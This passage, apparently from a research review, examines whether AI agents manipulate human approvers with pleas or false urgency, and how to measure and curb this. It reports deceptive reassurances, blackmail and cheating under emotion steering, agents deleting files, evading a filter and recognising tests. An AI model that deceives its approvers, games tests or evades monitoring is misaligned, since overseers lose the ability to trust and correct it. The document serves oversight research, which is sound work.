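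This is good evidence that training can make a model give more weight to its score, although it comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. The grader was a program that marked code, so the experiment does not show that models learn to please human approvers. The most worrying result for approval requests was a false reassurance. One copy of the late version wrote in its reasoning that the promise would be deceptive, made it anyway, and then used the tool. An approver could likewise receive a calm request that falsely promises to restore a backup if anything goes wrong.

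### Emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character in each story who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

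For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal space associated with that emotion. In one check, the researchers varied only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, so it was responding to more than emotional words.

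The "desperate" vector makes the word "urgent" more likely to come next. This is the most direct link between these internal patterns and urgency cues, but it is unsurprising because the vector was built from stories about desperate people. It does not show that the pattern causes agents to claim false deadlines.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activations as it worked. Steering changes the activations from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the emotion.

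One test used fictional scenarios like the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials. According to Anthropic, steering the model towards "desperate" raised that rate and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. Without steering, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. The deadline was real within the story, so the spike is not evidence that the model invents urgency.

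In the other test, the model faced programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated more often when steered towards "desperate" and less often when steered towards "calm".

The change did not always show in the text. When the researchers steered the model away from "calm", it cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Steering it towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but its reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. An approver therefore cannot assume that an agent is in a calm state because its request sounds calm. Rewriting the request in neutral language would change the wording but not whatever led the agent to propose the action.

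Steering shows that a pattern can affect behaviour when researchers strengthen it artificially, but it doesn't show how often the pattern does so in ordinary work. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, and neither test measured how the model words a request for permission.

These results are also compatible with imitation as an explanation, because Anthropic found that the vectors come from pretraining. Post-training changed how active they were. For example, it increased "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced "exasperated". *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of emotions in models other than Claude, including open ones from the Llama and Qwen families.

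What the vectors represent is less certain. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the patterns change a model's output without reorganising its attention and motivation as human emotions do. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the vectors may track the model's situation rather than an emotion. A model that has run out of options is in what people would call a desperate situation, so the "desperate" vector would become active whether or not anything like desperation drives the behaviour.

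Peiris points to Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. If emotions drive misbehaviour, this result is hard to reconcile with the finding that desperation leads to cheating. It makes more sense if positive emotions go with having a clear path and acting decisively. In that case, an agent about to do something destructive might write a cheerful request.

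If an emotion-like state causes the behaviour, developers could train agents to stay calm. If the situation causes it, that training might only improve an agent's tone, and giving a stuck agent an acceptable way to stop and report failure might help more. Soligo and colleagues checked whether their training had merely hidden Gemma's distress, and found that it had also reduced the internal signs. They warn that more capable models might learn to hide such states.

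### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could test the explanations by comparing three copies of the same agent. The first would get no further training. The second would practise a set of tasks and earn reward whenever an approver said yes. The third would practise the same tasks but earn reward only when its proposed action was factually correct, like the model that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness. All three would then write requests for pairs of tasks that differ only in whether there is a real deadline.

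The main result would be how often each copy claims urgency in tasks without a deadline. If the rate were 10% for the untrained copy, 12% for the copy trained on correctness and 40% for the copy trained on approvals, rewarding approval instead of correctness would have raised it by 28 percentage points. If urgency claims rose only in the tasks with real deadlines, the agent would have learned to report something approvers need to know.

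Testing the other explanations requires two more changes. Researchers would make some agents get stuck before writing their request, keeping the deadline and the stakes the same, and would steer some of those agents towards "calm". Testing imitation directly would also require pretraining models on different amounts of text in which people plead, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. That would be much more expensive.

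| Explanation | Prediction about false claims of urgency |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Common before any training on approvals, and rarer after pretraining on less text in which people plead |
| Reward | More common after training on approvals than after training on correctness |
| Internal states | More common when the agent is stuck, and less common when researchers steer it towards "calm" |

More than one prediction could be right. For example, training on approvals might strengthen a link between being stuck and pleading that the model first learned from novels. Peiris's reading also predicts that stuck agents will make more false claims, so finding more of them would not by itself show that an emotion-like state was responsible.

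The training should include some approvers who give in to pleas. If none do, the agent has no reason to learn pleading, and finding no increase in it would be weak evidence about agents trained with approvers who yield more easily. The test should check whether the agent pleads more with the approvers who give in than with the others.

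## Studies of how people answer agents' permission prompts

Training rewards an agent for pleading only if approvers give in, and how often they do depends partly on how often they would refuse bad requests that were plainly worded. Someone who already approves everything has no refusals for a plea to overturn. In recent studies, people approved many plainly worded requests that went beyond what they had asked for, and many admitted that they did not read requests closely.

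### A simulated day of requests

In an August 2026 experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions over an invented day of email and travel. The participants' assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven overreached by going beyond what the tasks called for.

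One group answered a prompt for every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and passed on the remaining ten, including all seven that overreached. People in the last group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They then saw prompts only for actions that fell under "ask". The table gives the share of prompts for overreaching actions that people approved:

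| Overreaching action | Prompt for every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
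| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

These figures do not show that writing rules made people more willing to approve. Someone firmly opposed to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" for private information and would then not see that prompt. The rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreaching actions and allowed 15, so people answered prompts for only 199. The study also recruited extra participants for this group alone after random assignment had ended.

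By a rough calculation, the missing prompts explain at most about a third of the gap between 40.3% and 66.8%. The calculation assumes that the rule-writers would have approved 40.3% of all 245 actions, or about 99, like the people who saw every prompt. Even if they would have refused all 46 of the actions they never saw, they would have approved 99 of the other 199, or 50%. The late recruits, chance differences between small groups or the rules themselves could explain the rest of the gap.

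A fairer comparison counts all seven actions, whether a person or a rule decided them. On that measure, the rule-writing group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that saw every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Excluding the extra participants recruited later, the difference was 25 points, though only 16 of the remaining participants were rule-writers. This is reasonable evidence that the rule-writing design as a whole gave weaker protection, but the groups differed in too many ways to show which feature was responsible.

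People may approve of some overreaching actions even on reflection. Many travellers, for example, would be glad to have someone confirm their flight. Without that action, the approval rate in the group that saw every prompt falls from 40% to 32%. Better evidence of mistaken approvals comes from questions that participants answered before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a rule-writer saw a prompt to do something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. Rule-writers approved 24 of those prompts without any plea from the assistant, though some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

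The group that saw every prompt took about eight seconds per decision and approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. If overreaching actions count as unworthy requests, these rates correspond to a threshold of about −0.66 in the signal detection model, so these approvers already tended to approve requests. Lowering the threshold by 0.29, the average effect of frightening messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, would raise approval of overreaching actions to 52%. Lowering it by only 0.1, the rough estimate for naming a victim, would raise approval to 44%. These calculations assume that all participants and actions are alike, and the effect sizes come from health campaigns and charity appeals.

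### What practitioners say they read

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners who use agents at work about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

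About 32% of practitioners check which file the request names, and 25% focus on the command or title. Someone who reads only those parts of the clinic's request would not learn about Mia. Most practitioners look more closely when a request seems riskier, with 77% doing so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges and 64% for unexpected requests.

Some approvers are already in a hurry before the agent claims any deadline. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. Another often approves requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something. An agent's claim of urgency may add little to that pressure.

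Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and link it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone cannot establish fatigue, because a perfectly attentive approver would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sound.

### When nobody reads the request

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm occurred in 158 of them, and the rest describe attacks that someone demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to support a decision. A few reports involved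 both.

People who had turned on automatic approval saw no request, so its wording could not have swayed them. In a related case, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Emotional wording is more relevant to the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, where approvers may have had little information beyond the agent's account. The analysis does not include a count of how many of those prompts contained a plea or a claim of urgency. Its counts also cannot be used to calculate rates of harm, because nobody knows how many prompts users answered for each report that became public.

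People who see a problem also do not always stop it. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents on live websites with 48 participants. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than how well they corrected visible ones. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people's success at stopping the remaining ones did not improve as much.

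Participants were more likely to step in when they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. An approver might therefore be more likely to allow a dangerous action if the request is bland than if it is alarming, since an alarming request at least signals that something is at stake.

### Fatigue, habit and earned trust

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approval fatigue is the short-term effect. Over time, people who let agents do the work get less practice at it and may lose the skill they need to judge it. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more of the work.

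A tired approver may accept an explanation just because it is fluent. If developers treat that approval as success, training could teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries rather than to plead. Software that predicts people's permission decisions could also reproduce their careless ones, even if it is as accurate as the model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which matched people's decisions 85% of the time.

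Mitchell and colleagues present no new measurements of approvers in their position paper. They address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not establish how much judgement people lose or how quickly.

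*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

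The rise in approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This suggests that reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, fits the evidence better than earned trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less.

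That inference is weaker than it looks, because reviewers often comment to request changes. A reviewer who approves more code will therefore tend to comment less, even if they still read every line. The study also did not measure code quality directly, and the agents received updates during the period, so some of the extra approvals may have been correct. Code review is also slower than answering a permission prompt, so the size of the change may not carry over to prompts.

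*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating trust from inattention because it controlled whether the agent's work was correct. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, had a defect that passed the available checks, or visibly failed those checks. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, but readily found faults after a visible failure. Real developers may have the same problem, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

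### Is a tired approver easier to sway?

The affect heuristic predicts that tired approvers will rely more on feeling, because they have less capacity to analyse a request. But they may also read less, and a plea won't affect them if they don't read it.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out a way of separating two such possibilities. It defines the habituation effect as the part of a tool's effect on people's decisions that comes from earlier exposure to the tool, and writes it as:

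habituation effect = (effect of yielding × chance of yielding, after exposure) − (effect of yielding × chance of yielding, without it)

Repeated exposure can therefore change how often people yield to a tool, what happens when they do, or both. It can likewise change how often approvers read an emotional plea, what happens when they do, or both. The wording's overall effect is the share of requests the approver reads multiplied by the wording's effect on those requests.

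For illustration, suppose that approvers say yes to every request they do not read. Of the requests they read but should reject, they approve 23% when the wording is plain and 32% when it is alarming, as in the earlier estimate. Suppose also that a fresh approver reads 90% of requests and a tired one reads 30%.

| Approver | Unworthy requests approved, plain | Unworthy requests approved, alarming | Increase |
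|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 31% | 39% | 8 points |
| Tired | 77% | 80% | 3 points |

Alarming language causes fewer mistakes by the tired approver than by the fresh one, although the tired approver makes far more mistakes overall. To add eight percentage points for the tired approver as well, it would have to raise approval of the requests they read from 23% to 50%, three times its effect on a fresh approver. That could happen, but no study of agents' prompts has measured it.

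Researchers have asked whether tired approvers read less, but not whether emotion sways them more, so the available data fit the first explanation better. Practitioners report skimming and approving by default. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study left fewer comments, which is only indirect evidence that they read less. None of these studies compared loaded requests with plain ones, so they cannot show whether the tired approvers who did read were easier to sway.

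A plea could also interrupt the habit. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. An unexpectedly emotional request might have a similar effect the first time. But a story about a sick child draws attention to the child, rather than to a fault in the AI's work as an invented citation does. The approver might read more of the request without examining the action any more closely.

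### The missing test of wording

Searches found no experiment that varied only the tone, urgency or justification in an agent's permission prompt. One may exist, but for now this is the largest gap in the direct evidence. The August 2026 experiment used the same plain descriptions in every group, and the paper lists varying the wording as future work.

The closest research is on permission requests from phone apps. In an experiment with 848 people and an invented navigation app, negative framing could steer people into accepting permissions, while positive framing could reduce acceptance when the reason for the request was unclear. In a study described by the German research centre CISPA, people often found an app's explanation for its request more helpful when it named the function that would stop working if they refused than when it described the benefits of agreeing.

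Wording can affect permission decisions, and describing the downsides of refusing may both inform people and push them towards approving. Phone apps usually ask for standard permissions, such as camera access, in text their developers wrote in advance, whereas an agent can write a new justification for each action and tailor it to what it knows about the approver.

The missing experiment could practically be run in the simulated day, with some prompts reworded at random. Starting from the 40% approval rate for overreaching actions, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52%, the estimate for alarming language. They would need about 2,500 with each wording to detect a rise to 44%, the estimate for naming a victim. The August 2026 study would have been too small for either test. The group that saw every prompt made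 238 such decisions, and because these came from only 34 people, they count for less than 238 independent ones. Researchers could also place loaded requests at random early and late in a long session and track where people look, which would show whether tired approvers respond more strongly to those they read.

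## Measuring emotional loading in requests and testing agents for it

Anyone who runs the missing experiment on wording will first have to decide which requests count as loaded, as will a developer checking whether a new version of an agent pleads more than the old one. People can label requests by hand, but an agent may send thousands, so researchers who study emotional language mostly use software. Existing tools recognise obvious emotional wording fairly well, but they can't tell from the text whether a claimed deadline is real. A test for false urgency therefore has to control whether the deadline is real as well as measure the wording.

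### Word lists

The simplest tool is a list that gives each word an emotional score. One of the largest, the NRC VAD Lexicon from the National Research Council Canada, scores words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal (how active or excited) and dominance (how powerful or in control). For example, "banquet" has a higher valence than "funeral", and "nervous" has a higher arousal than "lazy". The latest version, described in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), scores 55,001 English words and phrases on scales from −1 to 1. About eight people rated each term. When Mohammad randomly split each term's ratings into two halves, scores from the two sets correlated at 0.96 or higher on all three scales, so people agree closely about words in isolation.

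A tester could score a request by averaging the valence scores of its words. In the loaded clinic request, "fever", "frightened" and "sick" should lower the average, but "mother", "child" and "help" are probably pleasant words that would raise it. Ordinary words also dilute the result. If the three unpleasant words each scored −0.8 and the other 64 averaged zero, the request would score about −0.04, which is almost neutral. Counting strongly unpleasant words would separate the loaded and plain versions better, because the plain request has few apart from "losing", which is in both.

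Word lists can also give misleading scores to technical language. "Kill the orphaned child process" is a routine request on many computers, but a word list would score it as highly emotional. Mohammad warns that the scores reflect each word's most common sense, and says users in specialised fields should change or remove entries that don't fit. He also recommends comparing large amounts of text rather than drawing conclusions about a single sentence from its words. A word list could therefore help a developer compare 5,000 requests from an old agent with 5,000 from a new one on similar tasks, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to block a particular request.

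A related list, NRC WorryWords, scores about 44,000 words from calm to anxious, which is closer to what a study of alarming language needs. Its ratings are somewhat less consistent, with split-half correlations in the 0.8s. Neither list would be much use for detecting the pressure in "I need your approval in the next two minutes", which contains no emotional words.

### Classifiers trained on propaganda

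A classifier learns from passages that people have labelled, so it can partly account for how words combine. The most relevant classifiers come from research competitions on propaganda. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), teams built software to find propaganda in news articles and identify the technique used. The techniques included loaded language (words with strong emotional implications) and appeals to fear, which build support for something by making people anxious about the alternative.

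The loaded clinic request fits both definitions. "Her frightened mother" is loaded language, and "every minute we wait, another sick child goes without help" appeals to fear by making the approver anxious about waiting instead of restarting. The plain request should not be flagged, although a classifier might mistake its honest warning about lost records for an appeal to fear.

Researchers usually grade classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that use the technique with the share of real cases the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) reports that the best system from the 2020 competition scored 0.80 for loaded language but only 0.48 for appeals to fear. Another entry, CyberWallE, mislabelled 36% of appeals to fear as loaded language (*CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task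 11*, 2020). This confusion hardly matters to a developer counting emotional requests of any kind, but it would spoil a study of which cue does the most harm.

Jose and Greenstadt also tried general-purpose language models on the same task. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored no higher than 0.28 for loaded language and 0.16 for appeals to fear. In *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023), however, GPT-4 scored 0.53 for appeals to fear with one prompt and zero with another that included an instruction to reason step by step. Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between GPT-4's two results suggests that a tester should try several prompts before trusting any.

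Later competitions added techniques that suit approval requests better. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, use a list of 25, including appeals to pity and "appeal to time", the nearest match to an urgency cue. They labelled parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and social media posts in Russian, then trained a classifier for each language. Its F1 scores on sentences it had not seen were:

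| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Appeal to pity | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Appeal to time | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The zeros are less serious than they look because only 12 test sentences across the three languages contained an appeal to time, and just one of those was Bulgarian. The classifiers also had few examples to learn from. A developer that labelled a few thousand of its own agent's requests would probably get a much better urgency classifier than one trained on parliamentary debates.

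Even a good classifier may fail once an agent has a reason to evade it. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect persuasion in human-written texts after other language models had rewritten them. On English texts, the detectors' F1 scores rose by about 5% when the rewriting made the persuasion stronger and fell by about 20% when it made it subtler. If a developer penalises an agent for every flagged request, the agent may learn the subtler style, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to evade a filter.

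### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores text written by another model. It can work from written definitions and a few examples, so a developer does not have to label thousands of requests first. Applied to the loaded clinic request, the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues gave their judge might produce these labels:

| Cue | Definition in brief | In the loaded clinic request? |
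|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger, or inventing one, to stir excessive negative emotion | Probably: "another sick child goes without help" |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that what they do, or fail to do, is wrong or harmful | Probably: each minute of waiting seems to hurt a child |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing that time or supply is short | Probably: "every minute we wait" |
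| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | No |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society | No |
| Othering and maligning | Giving another group bad qualities or blaming it unfairly | No |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in information from other people or institutions | No |
| Doubt in perception | Undermining confidence in one's own views, abilities or memory | No |

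The plain request should get no labels. A judge that applied the definition of false urgency literally could flag the calm request, even though its 18:00 deadline is true, because the definition doesn't require the urgency to be false. The definition of an appeal to fear does require exaggeration or invention, but the judge can't recognise either in Mia's case without knowing that staff are taking urgent bookings by telephone.

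Akbulut and colleagues validated their judge on 499 model responses from 271 conversations, using 5,401 annotations. The judge was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It was right in 92.8% of the cases where it reported a cue, and it found 93.8% of the cues present.

The judge did much worse on a harder set, which the researchers built from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version had flagged. The judge's labels matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people rejected about 30% of the cues it flagged. This set left out responses that obviously contained no cue, so accuracy on ordinary text should be higher. All the published figures pool the eight cues, so they do not show whether the judge detects false urgency as well as guilt. The validation also covered only conversations about public policy.

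On a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with laypeople (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Akbulut and colleagues take the higher agreement with the judge as a sign that it has learned a fairly stable idea of manipulation, but 0.15 is too low to show much about the judge. It may mean that borderline cases have no settled answer.

Even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the requests it flags when pleas are rare. Suppose an agent pleads in 1% of its requests, and a judge catches 94% of those pleas but wrongly flags 2% of plain requests. (The judge flagged about that share of responses from a model that was only trying to help.) In 10,000 requests, it would flag 94 pleas and 198 plain requests. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so someone should read the flagged requests before concluding that the agent often pleads.

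A judge may assess a request better when it has another version to compare it with. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) describes a method that alters the model's internal activations to produce a more honest alternative to the response under review, then shows that alternative to a judge. This improved detection of dishonesty in various cases. A developer could try a simpler version by showing the judge each request beside its neutral rewrite and asking what the original adds.

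### DarkBench and biased judges

"Dark patterns" are designs that steer people against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 language models for them with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or encouraging a false sense of friendship
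- sycophancy
- anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as a person
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

The prompts provoked the intended behaviour from the models 48% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. The rates would be lower in ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial.

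DarkBench has no category for urgency, fear or guilt, and its prompts are chat messages rather than tasks that need permission. Its most relevant category is sneaking, since an agent that summarises a risky action could leave out the 5% chance of losing the records. Kran and colleagues also mention nagging and "confirmshaming" as patterns that other products might show. For an agent, nagging could mean sending the same request again after a refusal. Confirmshaming is wording the option to refuse so that people feel ashamed to choose it, as in a button that reads "No, let the patients wait". A tool that scored only the body of the request would miss that button.

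A low DarkBench score is therefore no evidence that an agent writes fair approval requests. DarkBench also records only whether a pattern is present. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) criticises safety benchmarks in general for relying on coarse yes-or-no labels. Such labels would put a mild "please" in the same category as an email to the FBI.

Kran and colleagues used three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which let them look for bias. The judges were mostly consistent, but Google's Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two did. A vendor that uses its own model to judge its agent could similarly undercount the agent's pleas. Judges from several developers and a set of requests labelled by people each offer some protection, but neither helps if all the judges and the people share a weakness, such as treating any calm message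 as honest.

### Matched tasks with and without a deadline

The clinic's calm request and its false-deadline request have the same wording, so a tool that reads only the text has to give them the same score, however capable it is. To find out whether an agent invents urgency, the tester has to know how urgent the situation really is, and the easiest way is to decide that in advance.

Each task in such a test would come in two versions. In one, the clinic's schedule shows that appointments open at 18:00, before the backup can finish, and in the other they open the next morning. Everything else stays the same, including the fault, the tools and the danger to the records, and the agent can look up the schedule in both. The tester runs 100 tasks in each version and counts the requests that claim urgency. An LLM judge can do the counting, because it only has to decide whether a request presses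 for a quick answer, which is far easier than deciding whether the request is manipulative.

Suppose that two agents, A and B, both claim urgency in 80 of the 100 tasks with a real deadline. Agent A also claims it in 60 of the 100 tasks without one, and agent B in only 10. The likelihood ratio, *L*, measures how much a claim of urgency should change the approver's mind:

*L* = P(claim | real deadline) / P(claim | no deadline)

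For agent A it is 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33, and for agent B it is 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the claims carried no information. If π is the share of requests that involve a real deadline, then:

P(real deadline | claim) = π*L* / (π*L* + 1 − π)

Counting requests gives the same answer. If 10% of each agent's requests involve a real deadline, then 100 of every 1,000 do, and each agent claims urgency in 80 of those. Agent A also claims urgency in 540 of the other 900 requests, so only 80 of its 620 claims are true. Agent B makes 90 false claims, so 80 of its 170 claims are true.

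| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims urgency when the deadline is real | 80% | 80% |
| Claims urgency when there is no deadline | 60% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.33 | 8 |
| Chance of a real deadline after a claim | 13% | 47% |
| Chance of a real deadline after no claim | 5% | 2% |

An approver who knew nothing about a request would put the chance of a real deadline at 10%. A claim of urgency from agent A raises that only to 13%, so the approver can treat its urgent requests almost like any others. A claim from agent B is a good reason to look at the request quickly, although it is still slightly more likely to be false than true because real deadlines are rare.

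The tester needs both rates, because an agent that never mentioned deadlines would make no false claims about them but would also fail to tell the approver about real ones.

The record of the agent's actions before the request can help explain the false claims. If the agent read that appointments open the next morning and then wrote "18:00", it invented the deadline. If it never opened the schedule, it guessed. If it misread an entry, it made an honest mistake like those of the Vending-Bench agents. Requiring agents to check the schedule before mentioning a deadline might prevent guesses, but it wouldn't stop an agent from inventing a deadline after reading the schedule.

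Some tasks should go badly, since trouble set off Claude 3.5 Sonnet's alarming emails. Some could make the first two repairs fail, and others could have the approver refuse once and ask for a better reason.

The same design works for emotional description. A tester could write two versions of a task, one in which Mia's appointment depends on the restart and one in which it does not, and count how often the agent mentions her in each. An agent that mentions her equally often in both is using her story whether or not it is relevant, which is close to what Gorin means by influence that fails to track reasons.

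### Original and neutral versions

Matched tasks measure how likely an agent is to make false or irrelevant appeals. To find out how many mistaken approvals those appeals cause, a tester could write a neutral version of each of the agent's requests and show approvers either the original or the neutral version at random. The tester already knows which actions should be approved, having set the facts of each task.

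The results have to keep good and bad actions apart. In this invented example, half the actions deserve approval, and both agents' wording raises overall approval from 55% to 65%:

| | Good actions approved, neutral | Good actions approved, original | Bad actions approved, neutral | Bad actions approved, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Agent D | 70% | 90% | 40% | 40% |

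Agent C's wording adds 20 mistaken approvals for every 100 bad actions and doesn't change how often good actions are approved. Agent D's wording prevents 20 mistaken refusals for every 100 good actions without adding mistaken approvals of bad ones. The neutral versions of D's requests may have left out a fact that approvers needed, such as how many patients were waiting, so the comparison also depends on how well the requests were rewritten.

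Giving each approver only one kind of request keeps feelings from carrying over between loaded and neutral ones, but it takes more people.

Using language models as the approvers would be cheaper, but it could distort both measures. In the policy conversations, the judge found manipulative cues more than twice as often when a language model played the participant as when a person did. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the difference to how simulated participants behave. Some had been told to resist the model's suggestions, which may have led the model to push harder. Simulated approvers are therefore useful for finding out which pleas an agent can write, but measuring how often those pleas lead to mistakes requires human approvers.

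### How many tasks, and whether the agent notices

A hundred tasks of each kind are enough to distinguish agent A from agent B, but not to measure agent B precisely. The 95% confidence interval for its likelihood ratio is about 4.4 to 14.5, so the chance that one of its claims is true could be from 33% to 62%. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, that range narrows to 42% to 52%. An agent that made no false claims in 100 tasks could still make them in up to about 3% of cases.

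These figures are calculated as if every task were independent. Running the booking fault 100 times with different patients' names would mostly show how the agent handles booking faults. Running 20 different situations five times each would be more informative, and the analysis should account for runs of the same situation being similar.

Comparing original and neutral versions takes more data, because only requests for bad actions can lead to mistaken approvals. Detecting the estimated effect of alarming language requires about 290 decisions on bad actions for each wording. If one request in ten is bad, which might be realistic, approvers would have to answer about 2,900 requests with each wording. A tester can reduce this number by including a larger share of bad requests, but approvers may then become suspicious and refuse more often than they would at work.

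An agent may also recognise the test, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own fictional scenarios. Suppose agent A recognises the test in half of the tasks without a deadline and makes no false claims in those. Its measured rate of false claims falls from 60% to 30%, and its likelihood ratio appears to be 2.67. The tester would tell approvers that 23% of its urgent claims are true when only 13% are. A newer agent would seem more honest than an older one if it was just better at spotting tests.

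A test is harder for an agent to spot when its tasks are built from real past faults, with the original schedules and logs. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can reveal some cases where it noticed, though an agent might notice without writing it down. The best check is to audit requests from ordinary work. A clinic could pick 200 urgent requests at random from the past year and compare each claimed deadline with the schedule. If the clinic had predicted from the test that 47% of the claims would be true and the audit found that 15% were, it should rely on the audit's figure. It should also check a sample of requests that claimed no urgency, to find real deadlines that the agent failed to mention.

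## Plain formats, independent rewriting and checks on claimed urgency

If an audit shows that most of an agent's deadlines are false, its developer can retrain it, but the new version may learn subtler ways to get approval. The developer can also change what the approver sees. A fixed form leaves little room for a plea, a separate model can rewrite the request in neutral language, and software can check a deadline before the approver sees it. Researchers have tested only parts of these remedies on agents' approval requests, and none of the tests described here varied emotional wording or claimed deadlines.

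| Remedy | Tests on agents' approval requests | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Cards built from the action itself, with language models as approvers | Handovers between hospital staff |
| Showing consequences | One study with 80 people | Browser security warnings |
| Neutral rewriting | None found | Rewriting of encyclopedia and news text |
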